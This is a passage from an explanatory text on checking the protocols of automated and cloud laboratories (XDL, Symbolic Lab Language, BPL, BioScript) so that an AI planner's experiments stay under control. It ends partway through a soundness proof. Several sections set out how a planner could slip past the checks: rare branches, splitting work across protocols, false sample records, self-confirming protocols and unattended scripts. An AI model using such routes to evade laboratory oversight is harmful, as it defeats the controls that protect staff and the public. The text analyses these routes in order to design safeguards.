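Turing proved that no program can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Deciding this is called the *halting problem*. Suppose such a predictor existed. A programmer could then write a program that runs the predictor on its own code, loops forever if the answer is "it stops", and stops if the answer is "it runs forever". The predictor would be wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

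A laboratory is more likely to worry about what a robot does than about an endless run wasting the robot's time. *Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, extends Turing's result to every kind of behaviour. If some programs in a Turing-complete language have a certain behaviour and others do not, no checker can always tell which programs have it.

XDL offers a simple illustration. Take any Turing machine M and write a file with two parts:

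```
1. Run M in the vials until it halts.
2. Add reagent B to the flask.
```

The robot adds B only if M halts. No checker can determine for every file whether the robot will add B, because that would require solving the halting problem, which is impossible.

This rules out a checker that gives a correct yes or no for every file. Several more modest checks still work:

- **Searching the text.** If no reagent in the file is B, the robot will not add B, however complicated the loops are (assuming that the bottles match their labels). A laboratory can reject every file that lists B. That is safe, but it also rejects files in which the robot would never reach the step.
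- **Setting a limit.** Software can always work out whether a program stops within 1,000 steps for a given set of sensor readings, by simulating 1,000 steps.
- **Blocking during the run.** The controller does not have to predict whether the program will reach a forbidden step. It can refuse to carry out the step if the program gets there.

Mathematicians can also settle the question for particular groups of programs, since Rice's theorem does not make every individual program unpredictable. The supplement to Gahler and colleagues' paper treats Busy Beaver values beyond four states as estimates, but Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, proved that the longest-running five-state machine that eventually halts takes 47,176,870 steps. They enumerated 181,385,789 machines and decided whether each one halts. This was the first new Busy Beaver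 value in over 40 years, so such work can be very hard even for tiny programs.

### Eight million configurations and a million paths

These theorems assume unlimited memory, but the Chemputer had eight tape vials. Gahler and colleagues reply that every program that halts uses only a finite amount of tape, and that one can describe how to build a longer tape even if the universe has too few atoms for it. People call ordinary computers Turing complete on the same basis. This is a reasonable way to classify a language, but a laboratory checks protocols for a particular machine with limited memory.

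For the vial computer, software could check everything. The program clears its stored answers at the start of each cycle, so the vials hold all the information that passes from one cycle to the next. There are 4⁸ ways to fill the tape, 8 head positions and 4² ways to fill the state vials:

4⁸ × 8 × 4² = 65,536 × 8 × 16 = 8,388,608 configurations

With four possible colours, the rig has 8,388,608 configurations. (The paper's abstract gives 78 million, which matches the same calculation with five colours.) Each configuration leads to exactly one next configuration, so a machine that has not stopped after 8,388,608 cycles must have returned to an earlier configuration and will loop forever. At one cycle a minute, the robot would need about 16 years to visit every configuration. An ordinary computer can go through them all quickly, so the halting problem for this rig is easy to solve.

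A real synthesis is harder to check than the vial computer, even if it has no open-ended loops. The vial computer's program determines every colour the camera will see, but the readings in a synthesis depend on chemistry that the checker cannot fully predict. The checker therefore has to allow for both results of every yes-or-no measurement. Twenty independent measurements give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible paths, and forty give more than a trillion. Each path is certain to end, but simulating them all soon becomes impractical.

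Many questions can be answered without checking every path. Suppose a 100 mL flask starts with 40 mL of liquid, and the robot may add 2 mL after each of 20 measurements, depending on the result. The flask can never hold more than 40 + 20 × 2 = 80 mL, so this one sum rules out an overflow on all of the roughly one million paths.

Such shortcuts cause false alarms. Suppose instead that each addition is 4 mL and that a single measurement determines which additions happen, ten if the mixture is red and the other ten if it is not. The volume can never exceed 80 mL, but a checker that adds up all 20 additions will get 120 mL and reject a safe protocol. A more sophisticated checker would detect that the two conditions exclude each other, but working out which substances form on each path is much harder than adding up volumes.

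A planner could therefore hide something more easily with a rare branch than with Turing completeness. If the robot reaches a step on only one of the million paths, a few trial simulations would probably miss it. Searching the text would still find that step, but it would not reveal a harmful combination of steps that are each harmless on their own.

### Computing anything and making anything

Gahler and colleagues also conclude that the Chemputer can make any molecule with a known synthesis route, but Turing completeness does not imply this. A laptop is Turing complete in the same practical sense but cannot make aspirin. The vial computer had no heater or filter, so it could not even have purified alum. The paper does require "sufficient hardware", and its conclusion depends almost entirely on that condition. Conversely, XDL could describe a great deal of chemistry long before it supported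 branching.

Cronin separately argues that the chemputer is universal in chemistry. He first made the argument in *The Chemputer and Chemputation* (2024) and developed it with Pagel and Sharma in *Chemputer and chemputation* (2026). The 2026 paper describes an abstract machine whose tape is a row of vessels. The machine can do only four things to a vessel: add matter, remove matter, add energy or remove energy. Crystallization, for example, becomes adding energy (heating), removing energy (cooling) and removing matter (filtering). The paper asserts that such a machine can make any stable molecule that chemists can isolate, provided its hardware can take any configuration and correct its own errors.

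The argument uses induction, a method of proof that extends a result one step at a time. The machine can make simple compounds from their elements. Suppose it can also make everything that takes k steps. A compound that takes k + 1 steps must have a precursor that takes k and a reaction that turns that precursor into the target. The machine makes the precursor, carries out the reaction and corrects any errors. So it can make compounds of any finite complexity.

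The argument is weakest where it assumes that a suitable reaction exists and that the machine can carry it out. For many molecules, finding such a reaction is the main difficulty of synthesis. The definitions also come close to assuming the conclusion, because the 2026 paper counts a molecule as a target only if it is "accessible by chemputation". Under that definition, we learn little about which molecules the machine cannot make from the claim that it can make every target.

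The paper also sets a low bar for having made something. It requires only enough perfect copies for an instrument to detect, typically between a million and a hundred million molecules. If φ is that number, ε is the chance of an error at each assembly step and a is the smallest number of joining steps that could build the structure, the machine must attempt at least

N = φ / (1 − ε)ᵃ

copies. With a 5% error rate and 20 steps, only 36% of the copies are perfect, so the machine needs about 2.8 times as many attempts as perfect copies. Even a hundred million molecules of aspirin weigh only about 0.03 trillionths of a gram. The principle therefore concerns detectable traces, which may be far too small to use.

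The practical evidence is more modest and more convincing. Cronin and colleagues analysed 117 synthesis routes that their robots had actually run, at temperatures from −45 to 140 °C, and could express all of them in terms of the abstract machine. This shows that one language and one family of machines can cover a lot of ordinary chemistry. The sample contains only routes the group had already managed to run, so it cannot show that they cover everything. The group also lists serious obstacles, including incomplete knowledge of reactions and the difficulty of building hardware flexible enough for all of them. Adding branches to XDL removes neither obstacle, so Turing completeness expands the chemistry a planner can carry out far less than the word "universal" suggests.

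### Languages that always finish

A language designer can instead make every program finish by setting a fixed maximum number of repetitions for each loop and banning *recursion*, where a function calls itself. (BioScript, a language for laboratory chips, also has no recursion.) If a loop that repeats at most 10 times contains a three-step loop that repeats at most 5 times, the robot will carry out at most 10 × 5 × 3 = 150 steps. If every step also has a time limit, software can calculate the maximum running time before the run starts.

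A language in which every loop has a maximum number of repetitions can still have conditions. An "if" only chooses between steps, while open-ended repetition can make a program run forever. XDL's maintainers could offer a restricted version with this limit and keep the Measure step and the condition argument.

The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, has published a general argument for limiting a language's power. *The Rule of Least Power* (Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn, 2006) advises people to use the least powerful language that suits the purpose, mainly to make reuse easier. Other software can easily analyse a simple description, but often has to run a program to discover what it does. Less powerful languages are also usually easier to secure, and the paper suggests designing families of languages with simpler subsets, for example without recursion. Mendelsohn later cautioned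 that the rule applies to publishing on the web, and that it points out the drawbacks of powerful languages without forbidding their use. The reasoning carries over well to laboratories, where running a program to see what it does can use up materials or damage equipment.

Much of chemistry needs only a limited number of repetitions. A machine makes a peptide, a chain of amino acids, by repeating the same few stages for each amino acid, so the number of repetitions is known in advance from the sequence. *Universal peptide synthesis via solid-phase methods fused with chemputation* writes these stages as XDL blueprints. Even searches for better reaction conditions usually have a limit. The optimization software in *An integrated self-optimizing programmable chemical synthesis and reaction engine* stops when it reaches its target or a maximum number of experiments.

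Chemists lose more if the language also forbids early stopping. They then have to choose times and volumes in advance, which can lower yields and be dangerous. In one oxidation on a 25-gram scale, the Chemputer added hydrogen peroxide slowly and used a temperature probe to keep the mixture below 75 °C. A language without sensor feedback would be easier to check, but the robot could not have detected overheating in this reaction.

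A loop with both a maximum and an early exit avoids most of these problems. The chemist can write "add 1 mL of solvent until the solid dissolves, but no more than 50 times". The checker must then check that the flask has room for 50 mL, although the robot may need only 12. If the solid has still not dissolved after 50 additions, the robot stops and a person decides what to do. Chemists would have to choose sensible maximums, and unexpectedly slow reactions would need a second run. Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn warn that people write clumsy, unclear workarounds when a language is too limited.

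As with the dye, a planner can get round such a limit by submitting another protocol. To limit the whole series of experiments, the laboratory has to restrict the number of runs or the supply of reagents, which it can do whether or not the language is Turing complete.

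## How Symbolic Lab Language defines a permitted experiment

Symbolic Lab Language (SLL) has to cover the work of a whole laboratory, whereas Cronin's group built XDL around making chemicals in flasks. Emerald Cloud Lab, founded by Brian Frezza and D.J. Kleinbaum, runs a laboratory in Austin, Texas, that its customers never need to visit. Lab Manager's *This Lab Allows Scientists to Conduct Experiments Remotely at Any Time* describes how customers open an account, ship their samples to the company and design experiments in a program called Command Center, and how the company's staff then carry out the experiments.

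Customers can set up experiments by pointing and clicking, but Symbolic Lab Language code describes the experiments. Smith and Hou, in *How Emerald Cloud Lab is revolutionizing the laboratory using AWS*, explain that a customer can repeat an experiment by rerunning a few lines of code. Frezza and Kleinbaum (2026), in *Emerald Cloud Lab & Symbolic Lab Language*, document the language in 1,192 pages and report that it had run more than a million protocols by 2025.

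### Objects, models and operations

SLL code refers to physical things through two kinds of entries in Constellation, the company's database. An *object* is one particular thing, such as the liquid in a certain tube. A *model* is a type of thing, so `Model[Sample, "Milli-Q water"]` means purified water in general. The laboratory has to use the exact object a planner asks for, but it can use any suitable stock if the planner asks for a model. A team can also mark one of its samples as restricted, so that the laboratory uses it only when a team member names it as an input.

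XDL treats a reagent mostly as a name, while SLL links the name to a record of the sample's properties. The record can show that a sample is a powder, needs sterile handling or would damage the equipment in a glove box (a sealed chamber filled with inert gas). Software can use this information to plan or check a step. Somebody has to make sure the record is accurate, as with the labels on the Chemputer's bottles.

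The actions in Symbolic Lab Language are unit operations, such as Transfer, which moves a liquid or solid from one container to another. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Experiment* documents a function that takes a list of unit operations and creates a script to run them. Many operations also have their own function. For example, ExperimentTransfer creates a protocol for moving a known amount, and ExperimentFillToVolume, described in Emerald Cloud Lab's *ExperimentFillToVolume*, creates one for adding liquid until the total reaches a chosen volume.

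### A pattern for every option

A planner controls a unit operation through its options, and every option has a *pattern*, an expression that describes which values are acceptable. In the pattern for the amount in a transfer, this part deals with volumes:

```
RangeP[0.1*Microliter, 20*Liter]
```

It accepts any volume between 0.1 microlitres and 20 litres. The rest of the pattern offers alternatives: a mass between 1 milligram and 20 kilograms, a whole number of items, or everything in the container. The whole numbers are for things like tablets, and one of the examples in Emerald Cloud Lab's *Transfer* moves ten ibuprofen tablets with tweezers. The same reference page lists well over a hundred options, including these:

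| Option | What it controls | Accepted values |
|---|---|---|
| SourceTemperature | Temperature of the source during the transfer | −20 to 90 °C, "Ambient" or "Cold" |
| SourceEquilibrationTime | Time for the source to reach that temperature | 0 to 72 hours |
| AspirationRate | Speed at which a robot draws up liquid | 0.4 to 500 microlitres per second |
| AspirationAngle | Tilt of the container | 0 to 10 degrees, in whole degrees |
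| NumberOfDispenseMixes | Rounds of mixing after the transfer | 0 to 50 |
| BackfillGas | Gas let into a sealed container as liquid leaves | Nitrogen or argon |
| Instrument | Tool for the transfer | Pipettes, syringes, spatulas, scissors, chipping hammers and several others |

These limits mostly follow from what the equipment and staff can do. The largest permitted volume is 200 million times the smallest, which suits a facility that handles both very small and very large volumes but is little help in judging whether a transfer is safe. The temperature range is the same for every liquid, so the upper limit of 90 °C applies even to ethanol, which boils at 78 °C. None of the options in the table records the purpose of the transfer.

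A pattern sets a definite limit on a single request. A planner cannot order a transfer at 120 °C, however it words the request, because the maximum is 90 °C. The limit applies to each transfer separately, though, and a planner may be able to order many.

### Options left on Automatic

Most options default to "Automatic" so that customers don't have to fill in a hundred of them to move some liquid. The software then chooses an actual value for each based on the rest of the request and the sample's record. This is called *resolving* the options.

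Many of the rules encode ordinary laboratory practice. The software sends a fuming liquid to a fume hood and a sample containing living cells to a biosafety cabinet. It looks for pipette tips made of a material that the sample will not damage. If the planner asks for a warm source without giving a time, the software allows five minutes for heating. If the planner asks for tablets by weight, the software adds a pill crusher.

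Some defaults depend on other options. A robot's dispensing speed defaults to its aspiration speed if the planner has set one, and otherwise to 100 microlitres per second. Setting one option can therefore change several steps that the planner did not mention, much as XDL's compiler adds rinses that the chemist did not write.

A planner can get the resolved values before ordering an experiment. Emerald Cloud Lab's *ExperimentAliquotOptions* documents a function that returns the complete settings for taking a portion of a sample, in a form the planner can pass back to the experiment function. A human reviewer could use the same list to see the chosen equipment as well as the few values in the original request.

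Automatic choices make an inexperienced planner safer, but they are defaults that the planner can override. For example, it can choose where a manual transfer takes place. Whether a dangerous choice is then rejected depends on the validity tests.

### One call that passes and four that fail

Suppose a planner wants to warm some of the blue dye to 40 °C and put 10 millilitres of it in a new tube. The call might look like this:

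```
ExperimentTransfer[
  Object[Sample, "blue dye"],              (* this particular dye *)
  Model[Container, Vessel, "50mL Tube"],   (* any new tube of this model *)
  10 Milliliter,
  SourceTemperature -> 40 Celsius,
  SourceEquilibrationTime -> 10 Minute,
  Preparation -> Manual]
```

Before ordering the experiment, the planner can replace ExperimentTransfer with ValidExperimentTransferQ, leaving everything inside the brackets unchanged. This function tests the samples and options. All three numbers are within their ranges and the options are compatible, so the call should pass if the database contains the dye.

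If the planner changes the temperature to 120 °C, the call fails. The pattern for SourceTemperature catches the mistake, and the software needs no information about the dye or the heater to do so. Other errors take more information to detect:

| Change to the call | Rule that it breaks | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| SourceTemperature becomes 120 Celsius | The temperature range ends at 90 °C | The value |
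| SourceTemperature becomes 10 Minute | The option requires a temperature, not a time | The value |
| The planner adds an AspirationRate of 50 microlitres per second | Only robotic transfers accept this option, and the call specifies manual work | Two options |
| The planner chooses a glove box for the transfer | Watery samples are not allowed in the glove box | An option and the sample's record |

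The glove box rule is less secure than the temperature range. If somebody had recorded the dye as a dry solvent, the software would have no basis for raising an error. The planner can easily get past such a rule if it or its user can enter a false record.

The test returns true or false, but the planner can ask for more detail. Emerald Cloud Lab's *ValidExperimentCentrifugeQ* shows that the centrifuge function can also print the results of its individual tests. A language model could use those results to correct a rejected call and try again.

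Emerald Cloud Lab's *Validating Experiments* lists about 100 such functions, one for each type of experiment. It describes each in a single sentence as checking samples and options but doesn't name the individual tests, so an outsider cannot tell from the list whether any would catch the boiling ethanol. "Valid" seems to mean that the laboratory can run the experiment as requested. Each function checks one call to one experiment function, and none on the list checks a series of experiments or what the customer hopes to make.

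### From the cart to the bench

When ExperimentTransfer runs successfully, it creates a protocol object in the database. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Object[Protocol, Transfer]* lists the object's contents, including the author, samples, amounts, destinations and current status. The protocol then waits in a cart, as in an online shop.

The customer orders the experiment by confirming the protocol. Emerald Cloud Lab's *ConfirmProtocol* describes this as an instruction to begin as soon as possible, and the function rejects any protocol that is not in the cart. According to Emerald Cloud Lab's *Experiment Tracking And Management*, the customer can use one function to return a confirmed protocol to the cart and another to cancel it permanently.

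ConfirmProtocol is an ordinary SLL function, so a program that can create a protocol can also confirm it, unless the customer or the company has withheld that permission. A customer who wants a person to review an AI model's work in the cart has to arrange this, for example by letting the model add protocols to the cart but allowing only a person to confirm them.

Each customer has a number of *threads*, which limits how many protocols can run at the same time. If all the threads are busy, a confirmed protocol goes into a backlog. Once a thread is free, the protocol joins the laboratory's queue and waits for the necessary staff and instruments. The number of threads limits how fast a planner can run protocols, regardless of its ability, but not how many it can run in total, because it can keep sending more as others finish.

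When the dye reaches the front of the queue, an operator puts its container in a portable heater filled with beads, waits ten minutes, moves the liquid and replaces the lid. The planner can require a thermometer check before the operator continues. If the dye is still too cold, the operator can keep heating it until a second, longer time limit.

SLL puts a maximum on several other steps that end early when they succeed. For example, the operator or robot can mix a slurry (a liquid containing solid particles) until it looks uniform, up to a maximum that the planner can set no higher than 100.

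The physical result can still differ from the request. Some of the dye may have evaporated since the last measurement, leaving less than 10 millilitres. The operator then estimates what percentage of the requested amount moved, and the protocol records the estimate. If a container never reaches the right temperature, the software records the actual temperature. These deviations do not necessarily stop the experiment.

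The database also relies on simplifications, such as SLL's assumption after a transfer that any solid in a liquid sample has dissolved. If the dye has settled at the bottom of the tube, the record will give the wrong concentration for whatever the operator takes from the top, and later checks that use this record will use the wrong value.

### Work by robots and work by people

The Preparation option in the dye call can be "Manual" or "Robotic", and the software picks one if the planner doesn't. Robotic transfers take place on automated workstations that handle between 1 microlitre and 50 millilitres of liquid, so a person has to transfer larger amounts.

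The robotic and manual methods accept different instructions. A robot can mix a sample by tilting the plate, while a person can swirl the container on the work surface. SLL specifies the swirling as an exact number of clockwise rotations. The operator therefore does much the same job as the robot, following steps that the software has already fixed.

This extends what an AI planner can do. Robots are bad at many ordinary tasks, such as scooping sticky solids or opening glass ampoules, and a self-driving laboratory without staff has to leave them out. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Transcend the LAB* advertises manual techniques, including weighing solids and freeze-drying, that customers can script in the same way as robotic ones, so an AI planner can order them in code too.

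Human operators might also notice something that no validity test covers, such as a strange smell or a label that doesn't match the contents. It's hard to say how much protection this gives. An operator who moves 10 millilitres from one tube to another may know little about the rest of the experiment, especially if robots do some of the steps. Emerald Cloud Lab also does not require a scientific discussion before each experiment. *CloudCase Pragma x ECL*, the company's case study of one customer, presents it as an advantage that scientists keep full control of their decisions and don't have to go through consultants between design and execution. There could still be a separate safety review.

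### An unrestricted program that sends restricted requests

SLL's host language is the Wolfram Language, the general-purpose language behind the mathematical software Mathematica. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Functions* offers customers all of it, including thousands of functions for tasks such as machine learning, image processing, connecting to outside services and operating the computer. SLL therefore does not limit computing the way Autoprotocol's instructions do. A planner that writes SLL programs can calculate anything it could in Python.

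The limit comes at the point where the program asks for an experiment. Suppose the planner has measured the dye and wants to use less of it if it is too dark:

```
amount = If[absorbance > 3, 1 Milliliter, 10 Milliliter];
ExperimentTransfer[dye, newTube, amount]
```

By the time ExperimentTransfer runs, the program has made the decision and `amount` is a volume. The pattern tests that volume the same way whether the planner reached it with a thousand lines of code or a neural network.

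SLL avoids much of the difficulty that Turing completeness causes for XDL because its checks test each request after the planner's program has produced it. Rice's theorem applies to a checker that has to predict what a program will do, and the SLL checks don't have to predict what the planner's program will do. XDL's new condition argument puts decisions inside the protocol, so a checker has to consider both branches. In the SLL example, the decision is made before the protocol exists, so the protocol contains only the chosen branch.

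The disadvantage, as with function calls, is that nobody can read the whole plan in advance. Each of the protocols can pass its tests even though no document describes the series they form.

A program can order a series of experiments without a person restarting it after each one. Smith and Hou, engineers at the company, describe a service called Manifold that runs customers' programs on Amazon's servers. The company brought it into full use in November 2021, and it can handle about 5,000 scripts a week. A program can start at a set time or when the database changes, such as when new results arrive. Smith and Hou write that users can run arbitrary code with "full access to our laboratory APIs and database", where APIs are the functions that programs use to give the laboratory instructions.

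Their examples of customer programs are simulations and video analysis, not automatic ordering. Still, full access would let a planner leave a program running that reads each result and orders the next experiment. The company limits how many jobs each user can submit, which could slow such a program. Unrestricted code might also have effects beyond the experiments it can order through SLL, but that is a separate problem.

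AI models have used the language since at least 2023, when Coscientist wrote some of its instructions in SLL. Emerald Cloud Lab lists its employee Ben Kline as a co-author of that work.

### More measurement, less synthesis

SLL covers far more kinds of laboratory work than XDL. XDL had 44 top-level steps in 2020, compared with the roughly 100 types of experiment that SLL can validate. The numbers are not directly comparable, because XDL's Stir is a single action, while one SLL experiment can involve an entire instrument and its sample preparation. The difference in subject matter is clearer:

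| | XDL on a Chemputer | SLL at Emerald Cloud Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Making and purifying chemicals | Preparing, testing and measuring samples |
| Typical steps | Add, HeatChill, Separate, Evaporate | Transfer, Centrifuge, mass spectrometry, DNA sequencing |
| Work with living cells | None among the main steps | Cell imaging and sterile handling |
| Synthesis | Many reactions from the general literature | DNA, RNA, peptides and a few related products |
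| Decisions during an experiment | Conditions inside the protocol | Mostly in the program around it |
| Who does the work | The robot, after a person connects the bottles | Robots and staff |

About 20 of SLL's validation functions concern spectroscopy, which identifies or measures substances by how they interact with light and other radiation. The section on organic synthesis has fewer than ten, mostly for assembling chain-like molecules from standard units. In August 2026 the company's website still listed organic and synthetic chemistry as "coming soon".

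A planner could still do other synthesis, because SLL has functions for mixing, incubating, filtering and evaporating, and many reactions consist of little else. The lack of a function called "organic reaction" would not stop a chemist who knew which liquids to mix. The equipment, the recorded properties of the samples and any company rules would matter more than the missing function.

The company gives two figures for the size of its equipment collection. Its website mentions more than 200 models of instrument, while Frezza and Kleinbaum count more than 400 that the language can control. The larger figure may include equipment at other sites.

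The person who stocks a Chemputer's bottles largely determines what the robot can make. At Emerald Cloud Lab, customers can ship their own samples, so the same customer may control both the AI planner and the starting materials. The laboratory would have to check incoming parcels to have the same kind of control that a Chemputer's operator has automatically.

### Access to the language and to the laboratory

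SLL was exclusive to Emerald Cloud Lab until 2023. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Emerald Cloud Lab makes Symbolic Lab Language open source for research* (2023) reports that on 22 August that year the company announced an open-source release for research use. The company hoped others would write new protocols and add capabilities. By then, SLL had been used to run more than 600,000 experiments, and Carnegie Mellon University had nearly finished its own cloud laboratory.

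An open release makes it easier for researchers to study the rules and for AI models to learn the language. It also lets a laboratory that runs its own copy of SLL change the rules, for example by raising the 90 °C limit or removing a validity test. Those changes would not affect what Emerald Cloud Lab accepts. The limits constrain a planner only if the laboratory enforces its own version and the planner cannot edit that version.

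The company was still inviting customers to open accounts in August 2026. It offers academic packages and subscriptions, and will build and run entire facilities for large companies and universities. It advertises "AI Driven Laboratory Research" among other uses.

Outside observers disagree about how worried to be about cloud laboratories. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) includes them among the new businesses that could contribute to the spread of chemical and biological weapons. It also finds that they complicate export controls, which traditionally apply when goods or technical knowledge cross a border, but a cloud laboratory lets a customer abroad use equipment that never moves. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns against exaggerating the danger, because false alarms could alienate people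 whose help biosecurity needs. Many automated laboratories would not meet the definition it quotes from a US government framework on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which requires a cloud laboratory to be highly automated, have a range of abilities across the life sciences and accept protocols remotely through software.

Emerald Cloud Lab's public guides to SLL explain how to order an experiment but not which materials the company refuses or how it vets customers. Such rules may well exist in contracts, shipping instructions or internal procedures. The protocol record has a field for the date on which the laboratory "accepted" a protocol and added it to the queue, but the field's definition does not specify whether a person or a program accepts it.

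## What compilers and type systems can reject before an experiment runs

Symbolic Lab Language's validity functions test one request at a time. A compiler that receives a whole protocol can check more, because it can track a tube's expected contents from the first step to the last. The BioScript language comes with a mathematical proof about the chemicals that its accepted programs will mix.

A *static check* tests the written protocol before anything runs. A *runtime check* uses sensors and the current state of the machines during the experiment. The table below starts with the checks that use the least information about the physical world. The first six are static and the last is a runtime check.

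| Check | Information it uses | Something it rejects | Something it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | The text of the protocol | A step with a missing bracket | A well-formed order to heat a plastic plate to 500 °C |
| Declared resources | Lists of equipment and reagents | A centrifuge step in a laboratory with no centrifuge | A bottle with the wrong contents |
| Units and ranges | The kind and limits of each value | A volume of 10 minutes | 50 mL where the scientist meant 5 mL |
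| Container state | Starting contents and the effect of each step | Taking 300 µL from a well that holds 200 µL | A step that fails if some liquid has evaporated |
| Chemical compatibility | Chemical groups and a table of reactions | Mixing vinegar with bleach | A reaction missing from the table |
| Simulation of the robots | Models of the machines and the room | An arm movement that hits another robot | A liquid warm enough to kill the cells |
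| Live limits | Sensor readings | More heating at the maximum temperature | A hazard that no sensor measures |

A check further down the table does not replace the ones above it. A simulator that models only robot arms would not reject a program that pours vinegar into bleach, and a check for chemical hazards alone would accept harmless ingredients in a tube too small to hold them.

### Syntax, resources and units

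MADSci, the software that coordinates the robots in PRISM, performs the simplest checks. According to Hsu and colleagues, it confirms that a protocol has every required field, that the robots it names exist in the laboratory, and that each robot can perform the requested action with the arguments given. These checks do little to verify the order of the steps. An instruction to put a plate into a closed machine can pass, because the laboratory has the machine, the plate and an arm that can move it.

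Checking units prevents a different group of mistakes. Yang and colleagues point out that some centrifuges take their speed in revolutions per minute (rpm) and others as a multiple of gravity. For a rotor with a radius of r centimetres turning at N rpm, the force in multiples of gravity is

F = 1.118 × 10⁻⁵ × r × N²

In a centrifuge rotor with a 10 cm radius, 3,000 rpm gives about 1,000 times gravity. If the software read "3000" as a multiple of gravity, it would spin the rotor at about 5,200 rpm and triple the force. A language that requires a unit can convert the value or reject it.

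A value can have the right unit and still be ambiguous. Yang and colleagues give the example of "incubate for 24 hours". The 24 hours could start when the robot sends the command or when the incubator reaches a stable temperature, and one manual recommends allowing at least two hours for the temperature to settle. A unit check accepts both readings. To remove the ambiguity, the language's designers have to define when the 24 hours start.

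### Tracking the contents of a tube

Bota Biosciences released the Biology Protocol Language (BPL) in June 2026. Its paper, *Towards autonomous biology*, describes a *type system*, meaning rules that give every quantity, material or container a kind and forbid operations on the wrong kinds. Every quantity in BPL has a unit, every reagent has a declared physical form, and the compiler tracks the state of every container.

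Suppose a protocol uses a 2 mL tube to dissolve some powdered dye. A compiler that tracks form and volume could follow the tube like this:

| Instruction | Expected contents afterwards | Compiler's response |
|---|---|---|
| Add 20 mg of dye powder | 20 mg of powder | Accept |
| Add 1.5 mL of water | About 1.5 mL of liquid | Accept |
| Add another 1 mL of water | About 2.5 mL of liquid | Reject, because the tube holds 2 mL |

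The compiler could also reject a protocol that draws 0.5 mL from the tube before adding any water, because a pipette cannot draw up dry powder. Each instruction is valid on its own, so the compiler can find the mistake only by checking the earlier steps.

As with Emerald Cloud Lab's records, the tracked volume can be wrong if some of the liquid has evaporated, unless the compiler's rules account for this.

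BPL's type system aims to reject physically impossible operations. This helps make experiments reproducible and prevent wasted runs, but it is a weak safety standard because any operation that causes an accident is physically possible. A protocol that mixes two incompatible cleaning products can still have correct units, correctly declared liquids and a large enough container.

### What the score of 95.1 measures

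Bota also built BPL-COGEN, which translates ordinary written protocols into BPL. A fine-tuned language model with 30 billion parameters writes the code, the compiler returns any errors, and the model revises the code until the compiler accepts it, a cycle called a *verifier loop*. The compiler is deterministic, so the same code always gets the same result, regardless of how the model explains it.

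The developers tested the pipeline on 300 papers from the journal *Nature Protocols* and reported an overall fidelity score of 95.1. The score rates how closely the BPL version matches the published protocol, which is treated as correct, so an accurate translation of a bad protocol should score well. It does not measure what percentage of the experiments would work or what percentage of dangerous protocols the compiler would stop.

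The score also doesn't mean that 95.1% of the translations were free of errors. If it were the percentage of details translated correctly, a protocol with 40 details would contain about two mistakes on average. One wrong incubation time might make no difference, or it might ruin the experiment.

It is unclear whether the 95.1% figure was measured before or after feedback. The paper's abstract gives it as the result for BPL-COGEN, which includes the feedback loop. In its press release, Bota Biosciences (2026) calls 95.1% the "first-pass consistency" and gives 98.6% after two rounds of feedback from the compiler and simulation. If the press release is right, feedback cut the remaining disagreement by more than two-thirds, from 4.9 percentage points to 1.4.

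A compiler and a fidelity score catch different mistakes. If the source says 50 minutes and the model writes 5, the code can compile, but a comparison with the source should reveal the error. When the source is vague, both checks may fail to help. Bota gives the example of an instruction to resuspend something "in an appropriate volume". BPL requires a value but cannot supply a good one, as with the number of inert-gas cycles in XDL. The compiler can check only the volume's unit and whether it fits in the tube.

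The developers also tested BPL in the laboratory. They used it to build a library of samples for producing green fluorescent protein, a common marker in biology, and to transfer a chromatography method to a faster type of instrument. The same BPL source worked for both manual and robot-assisted procedures, with a pipetting robot used for the latter. These tests are stronger evidence of BPL's portability than of its safety.

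### Chemical groups as types in BioScript

BioScript checks whether chemicals are safe to mix. Ott, Loveless and colleagues (*BioScript*, 2018) designed it for a chip that moves droplets across a grid of electrodes by switching voltages on and off. The chip can also split, merge, mix and store droplets.

BioScript's chemical information comes from two US agencies, the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. They sort 9,800 chemicals into 68 *reactivity groups*, such as acids and bases, and rate combinations as Compatible, Caution or Incompatible. BioScript treats each group as a type. A material can belong to several groups, so its full type is a *union type*, a set of groups. The materials in the researchers' tests belonged to three groups on average.

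For the instruction `x = mix x1 with x2 for t`, the type system applies this rule:

- The program must not have used up x1 or x2 already, and t must be a number.
- For every group A in the type of x1 and every group B in the type of x2, the reaction table must contain a safe entry, R(A, B).
- The type of x must include all the groups in those entries, or in symbols, type(x) ⊇ ⋃ R(A, B).
- After the instruction, x is available and x1 and x2 are not.

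A small example with household liquids shows how the rule works. The groups here are simplified:

```
vinegar : {Water, Acid}
water   : {Water}
bleach  : {Water, Hypochlorite}

rinse  = mix vinegar with water for 10s
result = mix rinse with bleach for 10s
```

The first mix has 2 × 1 = 2 pairs to look up, Water with Water and Acid with Water. Both are safe, so `rinse` gets the type {Water, Acid}. The second mix has 2 × 2 = 4 pairs. Three of them are safe, but Acid with Hypochlorite can release chlorine gas, so the table has no safe entry for it and the compiler rejects the program.

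The type system caught the problem because the liquid kept the type Acid when its name changed. A text search for "vinegar" and "bleach" in the same instruction would have missed it, since the rejected line does not mention vinegar. Tracking types this way is an advantage over XDL's plain reagent names, because a planner cannot get around the rule by renaming a mixture or putting several harmless steps between the two chemicals.

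The researchers' software builds the table by taking two groups at a time and considering every chemical in one with every chemical in the other. If any pair of chemicals is Incompatible, it marks the entry for those two groups as hazardous. Otherwise, it uses a commercial chemistry library to work out the groups of any new chemicals that form, and adds those groups to the entry. It also adds the two original groups, because some of the starting materials always remain. The table has 68 × 69 / 2 = 2,346 entries, one for each pair of the 68 groups, including each group paired with itself. Building it took 31 minutes, but the software can reuse it for every program.

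The rule against using a material twice also applies when a program gives a liquid a new name:

```
x = sample
y = x
z = x      (rejected)
```

In most programming languages, y and z would both be copies of x. A droplet cannot be in two places, so the second line moves it to y and leaves nothing for z. A scientist who wants two portions has to split the droplet.

### What the proof guarantees

Ott and colleagues proved that the type system is *sound*. They wrote a formal model of how a BioScript program runs, step by step, with no next step for an unsafe mix or for a material that the program has already used up. A program that reaches such a point is *stuck*. The proof has two parts:

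- **Progress.** A program that passes the type check has either finished or can take another step.
- **Preservation.** After it takes that step, the rest of the program would still pass the type check.

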